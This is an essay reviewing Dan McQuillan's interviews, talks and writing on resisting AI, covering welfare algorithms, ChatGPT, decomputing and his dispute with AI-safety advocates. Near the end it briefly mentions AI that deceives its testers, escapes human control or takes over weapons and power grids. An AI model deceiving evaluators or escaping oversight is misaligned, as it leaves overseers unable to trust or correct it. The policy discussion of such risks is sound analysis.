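# Dan McQuillan's interviews, talks and podcast appearances on resisting AI

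## Who is Dan McQuillan, and where has he made the case of Resisting AI?

Dan McQuillan is Senior Lecturer in Critical AI at Goldsmiths, University of London. Bristol University Press published his book *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. He has a physics degree from Oxford and a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, according to the speaker's biography for *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum* (2026), his webinar at Western University in Canada. He then worked with people with learning disabilities, made websites with asylum seekers, led a citizen science project in Kosovo, and held digital posts at Amnesty International and in Britain's National Health Service, according to his Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*. His openDemocracy author page, *Dan McQuillan*, lists his Amnesty role as Director of E-communications.

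McQuillan first signed with the publisher to write a book called "AI for Good", he told Paris Marx in March 2023 in *Why We Must Resist AI*, an episode of Marx's left-wing technology podcast Tech Won't Save Us. He was based in a computer science department and knew the charity and public sector, so he thought he might help to bring in AI in the public interest. Then he looked more closely at how machine learning works and had what he called a series of negative revelations. Machine learning reminded him of neoliberalism, the politics that hands public functions to markets, and in particular of the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that a market distils all the available information better than any planner could.

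He didn't tell Marx when he changed his mind, but he was using the new framing well before the book. In *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, a talk at Goldsmiths on 1 April 2019, McQuillan (2019) said that tackling AI's neglected problems meant developing an antifascist AI. He was still proposing to build something then, but by 2023 he was describing himself to Marx as "a rejectionist or an abolitionist".

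### The argument, as he told it at the launch

In August 2022, McQuillan explained the book's full argument to Richard Kemp on the Transforming Society podcast, which his publisher runs. The transcript is in ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*.

McQuillan began by defining AI. He meant neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connections in a brain, which had taken over the field in the previous decade once the internet supplied enough data and computers became fast enough. He also meant the institutions that use these programs (he named the welfare system, the military and Netflix) and the social assumptions built into them. He calls all of this together the AI apparatus. Most of the harms he goes on to describe come from what institutions do with the programs, so a critic who replies that the software itself is neutral has not really answered his argument.

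Developers train a neural network by giving it many examples along with the outputs they want, measuring its errors, and repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal connections to reduce them. Talking to Marx, McQuillan compared this to turning the handle of a mangle. He told Kemp that the result is a set of correlations. The network registers which things tend to happen together, or who tends to be friends with whom, but has no model of why. When the subject is a person, he said, that amounts to "guilt by association". Kemp cited the book's example of image software that labelled people escaping a flood as people on a beach. McQuillan added the famous photograph of a girl running from napalm in Vietnam, which software might label as an undressed girl running down a road. The software's makers could score that label as almost perfectly accurate.

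The boom in neural networks followed the financial crash of 2008, when governments were cutting their budgets, and McQuillan thinks this timing also explains much of AI's appeal. Organisations short of resources want help rationing them. He says AI "doesn't produce anything" but is good at allocating and withholding things, and can do so for millions of people at once. YouTube picks videos this way, and a welfare office can pick claimants. Drawing on his book, Andrus and tang add that AI gives institutions an apparently objective reason for refusing people, which those people find hard to challenge. They make this point in *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, an essay for the technology newsletter Reboot ahead of its event with him on 25 August 2022.

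In March 2023 he put it more bluntly, telling Marx that when he realised machine learning mostly divides and ranks, separating the more desirable from the less, he thought, "this is an austerity machine!" His main example was Universal Credit, the British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. As he described it, the system pays the bare minimum, and if a claimant breaks one of its many conditions, sometimes a trivial one, it cuts the payment to 70 per cent of what it has itself defined as enough to survive on. Someone who works with claimants had told him that one of them called Universal Credit a "hostile environment", the British government's own phrase for its immigration policy. He said a Human Rights Watch report had made all this concrete for him, but that he had read it only recently and had written the book "without knowing these on the ground facts".

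The example supports his argument less than he suggests. Conditions and sanctions are rules that ministers write, and an official with a paper file could apply them. He did not identify to Marx a neural network that decides who loses the 30 per cent. Universal Credit is good evidence that a British institution wanted to ration harshly, and so might well buy a machine for ranking people, but it is not evidence of what such a machine did.

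His account of Amazon's delivery drivers, which he gave to Kemp, is stronger because it traces every step from the system's error to the harm it causes. Drivers in the United States work under AI cameras that grade their driving. Drivers report that when another car pulls in front of a van, the system marks the van's driver down as unsafe. The grade directly affects their bonus pay, and a driver who loses money finds it hard to appeal. McQuillan adds that everyone else then treats the person as a bad driver, so the label becomes part of that person's life whether or not it was ever right. He asked why the most advanced technology of the age should work as "a time machine into Victorian working relations".

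He expects a network to repeat the inequalities in the records of the past, because it has nothing else to learn from. He told Kemp that its biggest correlation is with the status quo. To explain why this is worse than ordinary unfairness, he draws on Hannah Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness, which means carrying out harmful procedures without reflecting on them, and Achille Mbembe's idea of necropolitics, the power to decide who may live and whom to leave to die. Speaking to Marx, McQuillan was careful to say that these systems do not order anyone's execution, but gradually take away some people's means of carrying on. *The Anti-Fascist Approach to AI* (McQuillan, 2022), a conversation with Alina Utrata on the podcast The Anti-Dystopians, covers similar ground, as well as Max Weber on bureaucracy and whether AI might bring back eugenics.

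The word "fascist" is on the cover because of McQuillan's view of what happens in a crisis. He told Kemp that for most of its history fascism has served the status quo, and that the powerful turn to it when the usual democratic methods no longer keep control. In his conversation with Marx, he cited the historian Robert Paxton, whose conditions for fascism are a crisis, a ruling class in panic and an available ideology that offers solutions. McQuillan thinks financial crashes, climate change, mass displacement and the pandemic have created the crisis. A technology that sorts people into fixed groups would then suit a politics of in-groups and out-groups.

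McQuillan gave Kemp the example of abortion. The US Supreme Court had just overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and the retailer Target had shown years before that a company could infer pregnancy from a customer's purchases. McQuillan said that, together, these made an inferred pregnancy that does not come to term a potential crime scene, with Uber's data available to show who drove the woman across a state line.

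This is the loosest part of the argument. Plenty of machinery has made working life worse without helping fascists gain power, and McQuillan calls the connection an "affordance", which commits him only to saying that AI could serve such an agenda. He also conceded to Marx that reactionary politics would be happening without AI. So his claim is that AI amplifies it, but he didn't say in either conversation how anyone might find out how much.

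### Why "anti-fascist", if AI is not fascist

People do question the subtitle. "I don't say AI is fascist," he told Marx, explaining that fascism is a political category, something people do together, and a kind of computing cannot be that. He does see a resonance between the two, because AI makes it easier to enclose, extract and exclude, which the far right already wants to do. His hosts have not always kept this distinction. The left-wing podcast This Machine Kills titled his 2022 episode "Refusing the Everyday Fascism of Artificial Intelligence".

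The "anti-fascist" half of the phrase is mostly about timing. Anti-fascists act before fascism arrives, because once it has arrived they are badly placed to do anything about it. McQuillan asks for the same attitude to AI. His example was a country that has stopped training doctors because it relies on AI systems, and cannot easily go back. He told Marx that the analogy should hold even for someone who finds nothing fascistic in the technology, and he seems to be right. The argument is about changes that are hard to undo, so a person could accept it while rejecting everything he takes from Paxton.

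The argument also needs the premise that refusing early means giving up little. McQuillan supplied it in the same conversation, saying that the harms are already in evidence while "the benefits are all speculative". If he is even partly wrong, refusal means losing some benefits, and somebody has to weigh that loss against the risk. The comparison with fascism doesn't help with this, since nobody on his side thinks fascism has benefits to lose. McQuillan himself had told Kemp seven months earlier that he loved playing with image generators, though he thought they only made collages of what came before.

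McQuillan (2025) later wrote on social media that he had meant the book to help pre-empt the convergence of far-right politics and the technology industry "that we are waking up to today". In the same post he used the phrase "fascistic solutionism", his name for technical fixes that respond to social crises by ranking and excluding people.

### Hosts and audiences

Most of the podcasts that discussed the book were on the left. They included This Machine Kills, Marx's show and, in April 2023, Trashfuture, a British comedy and politics podcast. Acid Horizon's *Resisting AI with Dan McQuillan* brought the book to listeners of critical theory and discussed its feminist and indigenous approaches to science. In Australia, he joined Burning Platforms, a policy podcast from the think tank Per Capita. *Bursting Bubbles with Dan McQuillan* (2025) put him alongside regular panellists who include the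 chair of Digital Rights Watch and the chief executive of a health company. His long interview on Machine Learning Street Talk in 2023 was one of the few appearances that reached people who build and study AI.

Two shows had McQuillan back. Utrata interviewed him again in 2025 and told subscribers in *Abolish AI!!* that they had discussed "why we should abolish AI". Marx spoke to him again about governments' rush to adopt AI in Tech Won't Save Us' *Decomputing For a Better Future*, which The Nation's *Decomputing for a Better Future* (2025) dates to 24 July. Marx also interviewed him for a series on data centres and released the conversation to paying supporters, with a free extract in Tech Won't Save Us' *Patreon Preview*.

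McQuillan tends to give versions of the same lecture at several venues. From 2024 the recurring subject was decomputing, his programme of less large-scale computing and more collective control over technology. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes him making that case in Malmö, at a conference on combining human and artificial intelligence. In October he gave *An anti-fascist approach to AI means decomputing* (McQuillan, 2024) online for the University of Essex, and the abstract for his talk in Turin the next evening (McQuillan, 2024) opens with the same words. He spoke on the same theme at the University of Siegen in *Decomputing as Resistance* (McQuillan, 2025).

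In spring 2026 McQuillan spoke about a new paper that treats AI as a symptom of an interregnum, a period in which an old political order is breaking down and nothing has yet replaced it. After the Western University webinar in March, he discussed the paper with Mél Hogan on the podcast The Data Fix, in an episode recorded on 7 April, according to Audible's *Simulation, with Dan McQuillan* (2026). A week later he presented it at a talk that Gray (2026) had advertised to a philosophy mailing list.

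| Date | Host or venue | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Transforming Society | Readers of a social science publisher | The book's whole argument |
| 25 August 2022 | Reboot, online event | Young technologists | The book and the politics of AI |
| 2022 | This Machine Kills | Left-wing technology listeners | "Everyday fascism" and refusal |
| 2022 | The Anti-Dystopians | Listeners on technology and politics | Bureaucracy, Arendt, eugenics |
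| March 2023 | Tech Won't Save Us | Left-wing technology listeners | Austerity, Universal Credit, ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Trashfuture | Left-wing comedy and politics listeners | "Dark Satanic Data Mills" |
| 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Machine-learning practitioners | The book |
| 11 June 2024 | Conference workshop, Malmö | AI researchers | Ecology of AI |
| 8 and 9 October 2024 | University of Essex (online); Nexa Center, Turin | Academics | Anti-fascism and decomputing |
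| 2025 | The Anti-Dystopians, second visit | Listeners on technology and politics | Decomputing, abolishing AI |
| 16 July 2025 | University of Siegen | Academics | Decomputing as resistance |
| 24 July 2025 | Tech Won't Save Us, second visit | Left-wing technology listeners | Governments' rush to adopt AI |
| 7 October 2025 | Burning Platforms | Australian policy listeners | Hype and inevitability |
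| March 2026 | Western University, webinar | Academics and public | AI and the interregnum |
| April 2026 | The Data Fix | Critical data studies listeners | Simulation, decomputing |
| 11 November 2026 | Goldsmiths research seminar, online | Academics and public | Scale |

Most of these hosts already agreed with McQuillan, or nearly did, before the conversation started. Marx told him near the end, "I completely agree." Kemp presented a podcast that exists to promote the publisher's books. Andrus and tang wrote that they already tended to blame AI's harms on business models and institutional motives, and praised the book for taking that view further. McQuillan proposes self-organised councils of workers and residents, and cites the Lucas Plan, a 1970s scheme by arms workers to make socially useful products instead. But Andrus and tang found these ways forward "vaguer than we had both hoped",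 and wanted to know what part, if any, people who build AI should play.

That is a sharper challenge than anything Kemp or Marx put to him. Neither disputed a fact or asked for an example of an automated system helping the people it sorted. McQuillan knew he had a sympathetic audience. When he complained to Marx that critics of AI always start by praising its potential for health and education, he added that one would not hear such praise on that podcast. The friendly setting let him think aloud at length and make admissions, but it also makes these two interviews a poor guide to how he answers someone who thinks he is wrong.

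McQuillan was also one of four organisers of a symposium at Goldsmiths on the politics of AI, which Hidde, a blogger, attended and wrote up. In May 2026 the Critical AI Network, a group McQuillan helps to run, held a three-day online assembly. The announcement, Goldsmiths' *How do we break something that is already broken?* (2026), opens with the premise that AI is a broken technology.

The network's organisers, McQuillan among them, also convene the university's 2026–27 philosophy seminar, the Centre for Philosophy and Critical Thought's *Yet Another Machine For Producing Gods*, which is free and open to the public online. Its fourteen sessions, between October 2026 and June 2027, pair technical papers on AI with works of critical theory. The first two sessions came under the heading "AI Does Not Work". One paired a December 2025 evaluation of language models in scientific discovery with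 a 1926 essay on how Neapolitans live with broken machines. The other paired a February 2026 paper on the reliability of AI agents with Marx's economic manuscripts. The podcasts seldom had time for technical readings like these, although developers have since replaced the models that either paper could have tested. McQuillan led the 11 November session, on scale, and assigned an August 2025 white paper on AI's growing need for electricity by the research group Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

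## What does he say about ChatGPT and generative AI, and does it hold up?

McQuillan sounded much more impressed by AI in 2022 than in the later seminar headed "AI Does Not Work". He was promoting the book in an episode that his publisher posted on 9 August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT came out (McQuillan, 2022). In the ResearchPod transcript, he told Kemp that language was "the big area of breakthrough" and that AI suddenly seemed to have cracked human communication. He called self-driving cars uncanny and the technology inside them unimaginably clever, though he hoped to move out of any city that adopted them. He also admitted to enjoying image generators.

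By March 2023 the admiration had gone. "I have nothing good to say about large language models," he told Marx on Tech Won't Save Us. Developers train these models, the programs behind ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text to predict the next or missing words.

His view of the technology had barely changed in those seven months. He had already told Kemp that AI was parroting, that it had no idea about the world, and that image generators lacked the originality of someone who solves a problem by looking at it completely differently. But now his own colleagues were using it. He told Marx that he was distressed to see academics "just rolling over", accepting ChatGPT as inevitable and looking for creative ways to write with it. He calls this attitude AI realism, the belief that AI is inevitable and people can only adapt to it. He thinks the moderates who hold it are more dangerous than the industry's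 boosters. Most people know to discount a booster, but the moderates present themselves as the responsible ones who will manage the technology for everyone else.

Even then, McQuillan worried less about chatbots than about the AI that institutions use out of sight. He told Marx that this AI has the most impact, and that it reaches people when they claim benefits or look for housing. He resented ChatGPT partly because, once Microsoft had put it into a search engine, it lent legitimacy to all other AI.

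### The "bullshit generator" essay

The interviews of that spring draw on McQuillan's blog post of 6 February 2023, *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it*, which calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" (McQuillan, 2023). He wrote that the model guesses at words, and that when a sentence makes sense to a reader, the guess was good enough to get past the reader's "sense-making filter". He explained the insult to Marx by describing a man at a party who pretends to know all about fusion physics and only wants to sound convincing. He dislikes the industry's word for false output, "hallucination", because it implies that somebody is there to hallucinate.

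McQuillan's boldest claim in the essay is that ChatGPT "becomes more harmful the more optimised it becomes". He argues that as its articles and computer code become more plausible, the remaining errors get harder to spot and people trust it more. As an earlier example of where trust in machine learning has led, he describes social security officials kicking in a single mother's front door because a predictive algorithm had flagged her as a probable fraudster. That algorithm was not a language model, so the story illustrates misplaced trust but is not direct evidence about ChatGPT.

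Much of McQuillan's remaining criticism is about labour. OpenAI had outsourced the tagging of obscene material to workers in Kenya who earned two dollars an hour, and he took this as proof that a supposedly self-training system needs hidden and badly paid people to keep it presentable. He also argued that investors and governments want software good enough to replace workers or, more importantly, to make their jobs insecure. The software doesn't have to work very well for this, because a manager can use the threat of replacement to hold down wages before anyone has tested it. He mocked commentators who expected ChatGPT to reduce "staff workloads" without leading to job cuts.

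Some of the essay is out of date. McQuillan complained that the models could draw only on the text they were trained on and could not cite sources. Chatbots now search the web and link to pages, although the claims they attach to those links can still be false.

In the original version, McQuillan wrote that ChatGPT's apparent reasoning rested on how often things occur together in its training data, so it would be good at 24 × 18 and poor at 23 × 18. The two multiplications are about equally hard for anyone who can do long multiplication, so a gap between them would suggest that ChatGPT was recalling answers instead of calculating them. The passage was removed within days. In the version that his publisher posted on 10 February, McQuillan (2023) says only that evidence shows the model's reasoning to be "shallow". The cut was a loss because the multiplication examples were the one part of his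 case about reasoning that readers could check themselves.

### How he thinks a language model works

McQuillan gave Marx his fullest account of the machinery. Take the sentence "The cat sat on the ___". The model assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap, and training rewards it for giving a high probability to the word that a human writer actually used. For a text of N words, the quantity to minimise is the average error

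$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word in light of the words before it. If it gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the error on that word is about 1.39. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.69. Backpropagation is the procedure for finding the adjustment. It works backwards from the error through the network and calculates how much each connection contributed. McQuillan's "mathematical minimization" is this process, repeated over an enormous amount of text.

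McQuillan thinks recent progress in AI came mainly from scale, and he told Marx that people in the industry understood this. He said transformers, the network design behind current language models, had changed a lot but nothing fundamental. He listens to an industry podcast, This Week in Machine Learning, to keep up with the industry's thinking.

He concludes that "there's absolutely no reasoning involved". He says the model contains only learned numbers that minimise an error, so any meaning in the output comes from us. He compared its understanding with that of a Teletype machine.

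The description is broadly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The training target doesn't determine how the finished network meets it. If a program reliably gives the right digits after "23 × 18 =", and after thousands of other sums that weren't in its training text, it must be doing something equivalent to multiplication, even if its developers only trained it to predict the next word. Whether a given model does this is a question about its behaviour. McQuillan's two sums were the right sort of evidence, but his argument to Marx draws a conclusion without considering how the model behaves.

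Developers have also changed the training target. They train what they call reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on problems whose answers a program can check, and they reinforce the attempts that turn out to be correct. McQuillan had told Marx that reinforcement learning was one more variation on the theme of optimisation, which is right. But he had also said that a language model's "only goal is to be plausible", which doesn't describe these models well because they are rewarded for correct answers.

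He is also slightly wrong about the human feedback stage, which he describes in the essay as a monitoring system meant to constrain the output. In practice, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model itself. He is right that this does not erase what the model learned from the raw internet.

Stürmer and Carrigan, who reviewed McQuillan's book for the London School of Economics' review site, found its explanations of machine learning "brilliantly clear" but its core argument "not very technical". They saw a disconnect between the technical parts and the social analysis, and asked to what extent the book was about AI at all. They thought McQuillan rarely goes beyond twentieth-century theorists' anti-fascist critique of bureaucracy, and so misses what is specific to the current technology, which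 his training equips him to explain. They also thought his advice comes down to "Don't do it". They accepted that he might be right, but wanted him to explore whether AI could help with, say, decentralised coordination or fairer allocation of resources.

McQuillan described his method to Marx in almost the opposite way from the reviewers, saying he tries to begin with what AI does as a material technology, before what newspapers or sociologists think it does. That is a fair description of his work on systems that rank people, since his complaint about guilt by association depends on how a network finds correlations. The reviewers' complaint better fits his work on chatbots, even though language models were peripheral to the book they were reviewing. The ChatGPT essay's points about low pay in Kenya and the threat to jobs don't depend on its account of transformers and the guessing game. This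 weakens the essay as an analysis of language models, but it also means that many of his political claims can hold despite his technical mistakes.

### From "bullshit" to "incapable"

McQuillan kept making this claim as the systems changed. In June 2025 he told a university seminar that language models only simulate summarising and that the new reasoning models only simulate reasoning. One theme of his book chapter *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (McQuillan, 2025) is how AI "itself fails to deliver".

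McQuillan used his strongest wording about AI's performance in March 2026, when he called it "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims" in the abstract of his Western University webinar. He asked why it continued to attract massive investment, and answered that AI is a fake solution whose failings reveal a deeper breakdown. His April Data Fix episode about the accompanying paper was titled "Simulation". The abstract of *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026) omits the claim about performance and describes AI as a contradiction that reveals others. By September he was making the claim again, describing the technology in *Beyond AI* as "unable to deliver on its promises".

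In 2023 McQuillan warned that better models would do more harm, but by 2026 he was starting from the premise that the technology doesn't work. This is a bigger change than it looks, because improvements in the technology strengthen the first argument and weaken the second. The diagnosis in the webinar abstract depends on the 2026 premise, since the investment is only puzzling if AI has little use. If AI is useful for some things, investors may be paying for those, and perhaps paying too much.

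### What the mathematics of 2026 does to the claim

In October 2026 OpenAI's models produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), along with a version in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

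This is a very direct test of McQuillan's claim to Marx that when a model's output seems reasonable, "that's us". Lean checks proofs mechanically, without a human reader's goodwill or imagination, so a proof that merely sounds convincing fails. The models also could not have copied the answer from their training text, because nobody had written it down.

His remark to Kemp that AI's biggest correlation is with the status quo holds up no better. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would have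 produced that answer instead.

A proof that passes the check is a proof, even if the model that produced it was only imitating reasoning without understanding anything. Perhaps models do only imitate it, as someone who agrees with McQuillan could argue from the word "simulate". But if "no reasoning" is only a claim about inner understanding, it doesn't help anyone work out what AI can or can't be used for. McQuillan himself told Kemp in 2022 that he wasn't really interested in whether a machine is intelligent, because his interest was in "what this stuff does in the world", and by that standard the claim is wrong.

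Whether AI is "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims" depends on whose claims McQuillan means. AI's promoters said it would prove theorems, and it does. OpenAI also says its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning human-like intelligence in every area, benefits all of humanity, and proving theorems cannot show that it will. But "functionally" refers to whether the technology works, so that is the word McQuillan would do best to drop.

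McQuillan would do better to make a narrower complaint about reliability. In October, the Centre for Philosophy and Critical Thought assigned a paper on agent reliability whose co-authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. A system can solve a famous problem and still fail at routine jobs too often for anyone to leave it unsupervised. Mathematicians can tolerate those failures because they can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that checks out.

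McQuillan would reject AI even if it were better engineered. He told Marx about his exchanges with Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI who wants to improve it by combining it with older, rule-based AI. "I'm just not interested," McQuillan said, because he sees every form of AI he has encountered as a product of neoliberalism or the Cold War. His refusal doesn't depend on AI being incapable, so it is odd that he has relied more heavily on that claim as the evidence against it has grown.

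### Are the benefits still speculative?

In the essay, McQuillan wrote that AI's "social benefits are still speculative" while its harms "have been empirically demonstrated". Speaking with Marx, he said that all of AI's benefits were speculative, not just the social ones, and offered to defend that claim.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). That many people are probably getting something from the technology, but use is weak evidence of benefit, since a student who hands in a generated essay may be worse off for it.

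Programming offers better evidence, but it is mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). The increase in releases is a real gain, but if people aren't downloading much more software, it is unclear how much anyone outside the firms that write it benefits.

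He et al. (July 2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. An economist would count this as productivity, but McQuillan would probably focus on the order, since management set the new pace and the study does not establish that the developers gained anything from meeting it.

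So the version he gave Marx is false, and the one in the essay is still arguable. But his comparison was lopsided from the start. He weighed harms from systems that institutions were already using against promises about AI doctors and teachers from people like OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He left out small benefits that people already had, including the fun he'd had with image generators.

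### Errors that nobody catches

McQuillan's warning that better models can do more harm has held up best. Harm grows only if people check the answers less, or use the model more, by enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes ten errors in a hundred answers and its users catch nine. Developers then reduce the errors to one in a hundred, but users have stopped checking and miss it. One error per hundred answers still gets through, so if people now ask twice as many questions, the number of uncaught errors doubles. McQuillan asserted that harm would grow and offered no measurements, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the model being stupid.

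McQuillan told Marx that he was particularly concerned about mental health. He imagined that the people running underfunded therapy programmes were already looking at GPT models and thinking, "Maybe that's the answer." Marx responded with the case of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, far weaker than ChatGPT, that played a psychotherapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when people believed that it understood them.

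Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no program can certify that a benefit claimant is not a fraudster, or that a piece of advice suits a therapy patient in distress. A mathematician who gets a bad proof from a model loses some computing time, but if an official wrongly flags a claimant, the claimant can lose the rent money and then has to prove the mistake to the office that made it.

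## What does he say about regulation, AI safety and government use of AI?

McQuillan distrusts most of the people who offer to decide whether a welfare office may use AI at all, including the moderates he considers more dangerous than AI's boosters. In March 2023 he complained to Marx on Tech Won't Save Us that these experts propose to manage AI for the common good and also get to define what the common good is.

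McQuillan judges them partly by the governments that share their outlook. He said the harms he expects from AI are a more intense form of harms that liberal democracies already cause, and gave the example of "responsible authorities" who close borders so that people die in the desert or the Mediterranean. He also complained to Marx about critics who start by praising AI's potential, and in a November 2025 social media post he called the habit "fake even-handedness".

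An expert can want to shape AI without thinking it inevitable. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026), a professor of AI and society at King's College London, calls herself a tech optimist, up to a point. She rejects inevitability as firmly as McQuillan does, and says people are frustrated at having no say in how technology develops. Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, think Labour's approach risks strengthening tech monopolies, but they want a better AI strategy, with wider access, independent research and different ownership. McQuillan disagrees with people like them over whether AI would be worth having on those terms, and accusing them of fatalism doesn't settle that question.

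Experts working through the existing system have also got harmful software switched off. In the notes to the 2023 episode, Marx mentions that Britain had to scrap a racist algorithm for visa applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove had taken the Home Office to court, and officials gave way in 2020, before the hearing.

### Extinction, and who is already at risk

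McQuillan told Marx that OpenAI's talk of being a careful custodian of artificial general intelligence was "basically marketing stuff", though he thought it also expressed a real ideology. He said he hoped the industry's "spacefaring" visionaries would leave on their rockets and not come back.

The ideology's two main terms are existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, a critical account, Crary (2026) stresses that for Bostrom these prospects included humans developing into something posthuman. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks, because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

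Solarpunk Now!'s 2023 podcast with McQuillan, *AI is Already Existential*, uses "existential" in another sense. Its host, Luka Dowell, wrote in the episode notes that AI already endangers people's freedom, livelihoods and survival, so nobody needs to wait for the singularity, the imagined moment when machine intelligence escapes human control. The title is the show's, but it fits what McQuillan told Marx about systems that gradually take away some people's means of living. It is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores those people, but it doesn't show that the larger danger is imaginary, because AI could threaten both some people's lives and everyone's.

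McQuillan (2025) made the case more fully in *Labour's AI Action Plan*, an essay for Computer Weekly on 14 January. He argued that AI safety exists to prevent an imagined extinction and does nothing about the everyday harms of AI that works badly. He traced the belief in general intelligence to Victorian eugenicists such as Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who ranked people by supposed ability. He also thought the belief was convenient for the industry, because emissions targets that slow the building of a superintelligent machine look small-minded if only that machine can solve climate change.

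His best argument is against longtermist arithmetic. He mentions $10^{54}$ virtual future humans, whose interests would outweigh any harm to people alive now. (The figure seems to be Bostrom's, who gave it as years of simulated life.) If an action lowers the chance of extinction by $d$, and $V$ people would otherwise live, a longtermist can credit the action with

$$V \times d$$

expected lives. With $V = 10^{54}$, even a reduction of one part in $10^{40}$ is worth $10^{14}$ lives, roughly a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. No welfare claimant can compete with that, and McQuillan is right to be alarmed by a method that produces such answers.

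People can worry about extinction without counting future generations. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 1 per cent chance of AI killing everyone comes to 80 million expected deaths. McQuillan's objection to longtermism doesn't apply to someone who worries for that reason. His history of eugenics has a similar gap. Pearson also developed the correlation coefficient, which epidemiologists still use. An AI system that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not "general intelligence" is a respectable idea.

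McQuillan also wrote that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had infiltrated American and British policy circles and brought about the safety agenda. This is partly true, though "infiltrated" makes it sound more secret than it was. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that in Europe the warning about extinction appeared in a speech to the EU parliament, and that the European Commission put Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who speaks publicly about such risks, in charge of a working group. McQuillan was also right that Britain's AI Safety Institute was not set up with welfare claimants in mind. A month after his essay, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime.

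The marketing explanation has become harder to defend. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. By September several chief executives were calling for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving them offices, badges and company laptops. Other tech leaders resented the suggestion that they couldn't ensure safety on their own.

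The warnings may be commercially motivated and still be true. *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public as the warnings grew louder, and asked whether this was hype or coincidence. A company may gain by making its product sound powerful, or by inviting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. These motives explain executives' warnings better than those of employees who ask for their own work to be slowed.

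### Do present harms and extreme risks compete?

McQuillan's complaint is partly about what gets attention. Hanna and Bender take a similar view in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, and want policy to focus on not using the technology to hurt people.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but no less about present harms, which already worried them more. This is good evidence about the public but little evidence of how a minister divides a budget, where money for one institute may well mean less for another.

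The strongest reply to McQuillan is that rules meant to limit extreme AI risks could also help the benefits claimants he discusses, even if he is right that extinction is a fantasy. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues list social injustice and mass surveillance alongside loss of control over AI. They want governments to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors access to companies' systems. These measures could help a regulator find a biased benefits model as well as one that deceives its testers, and it might find neither without them.

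A version of the reply also comes from McQuillan's own side of politics. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips criticises people on the left who dismiss warnings as "criti-hype", meaning alarm that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies. Phillips wants organised labour and state regulation to confront the dangers together. A week later, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic points to damage in health care, education and war, which is compatible with Phillips's argument.

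McQuillan doesn't seem to have answered this reply. His Computer Weekly essay explains where the belief in extreme risk came from and whom it serves, but that doesn't settle whether it is correct. The abstract of *Beyond AI*, which McQuillan published in September 2026, doesn't mention the subject. Perhaps he thinks a technology that can't work as promised can't threaten humanity either. But even if AI were as unreliable as he believes, an AI system in charge of weapons or a power grid could still do enormous damage.

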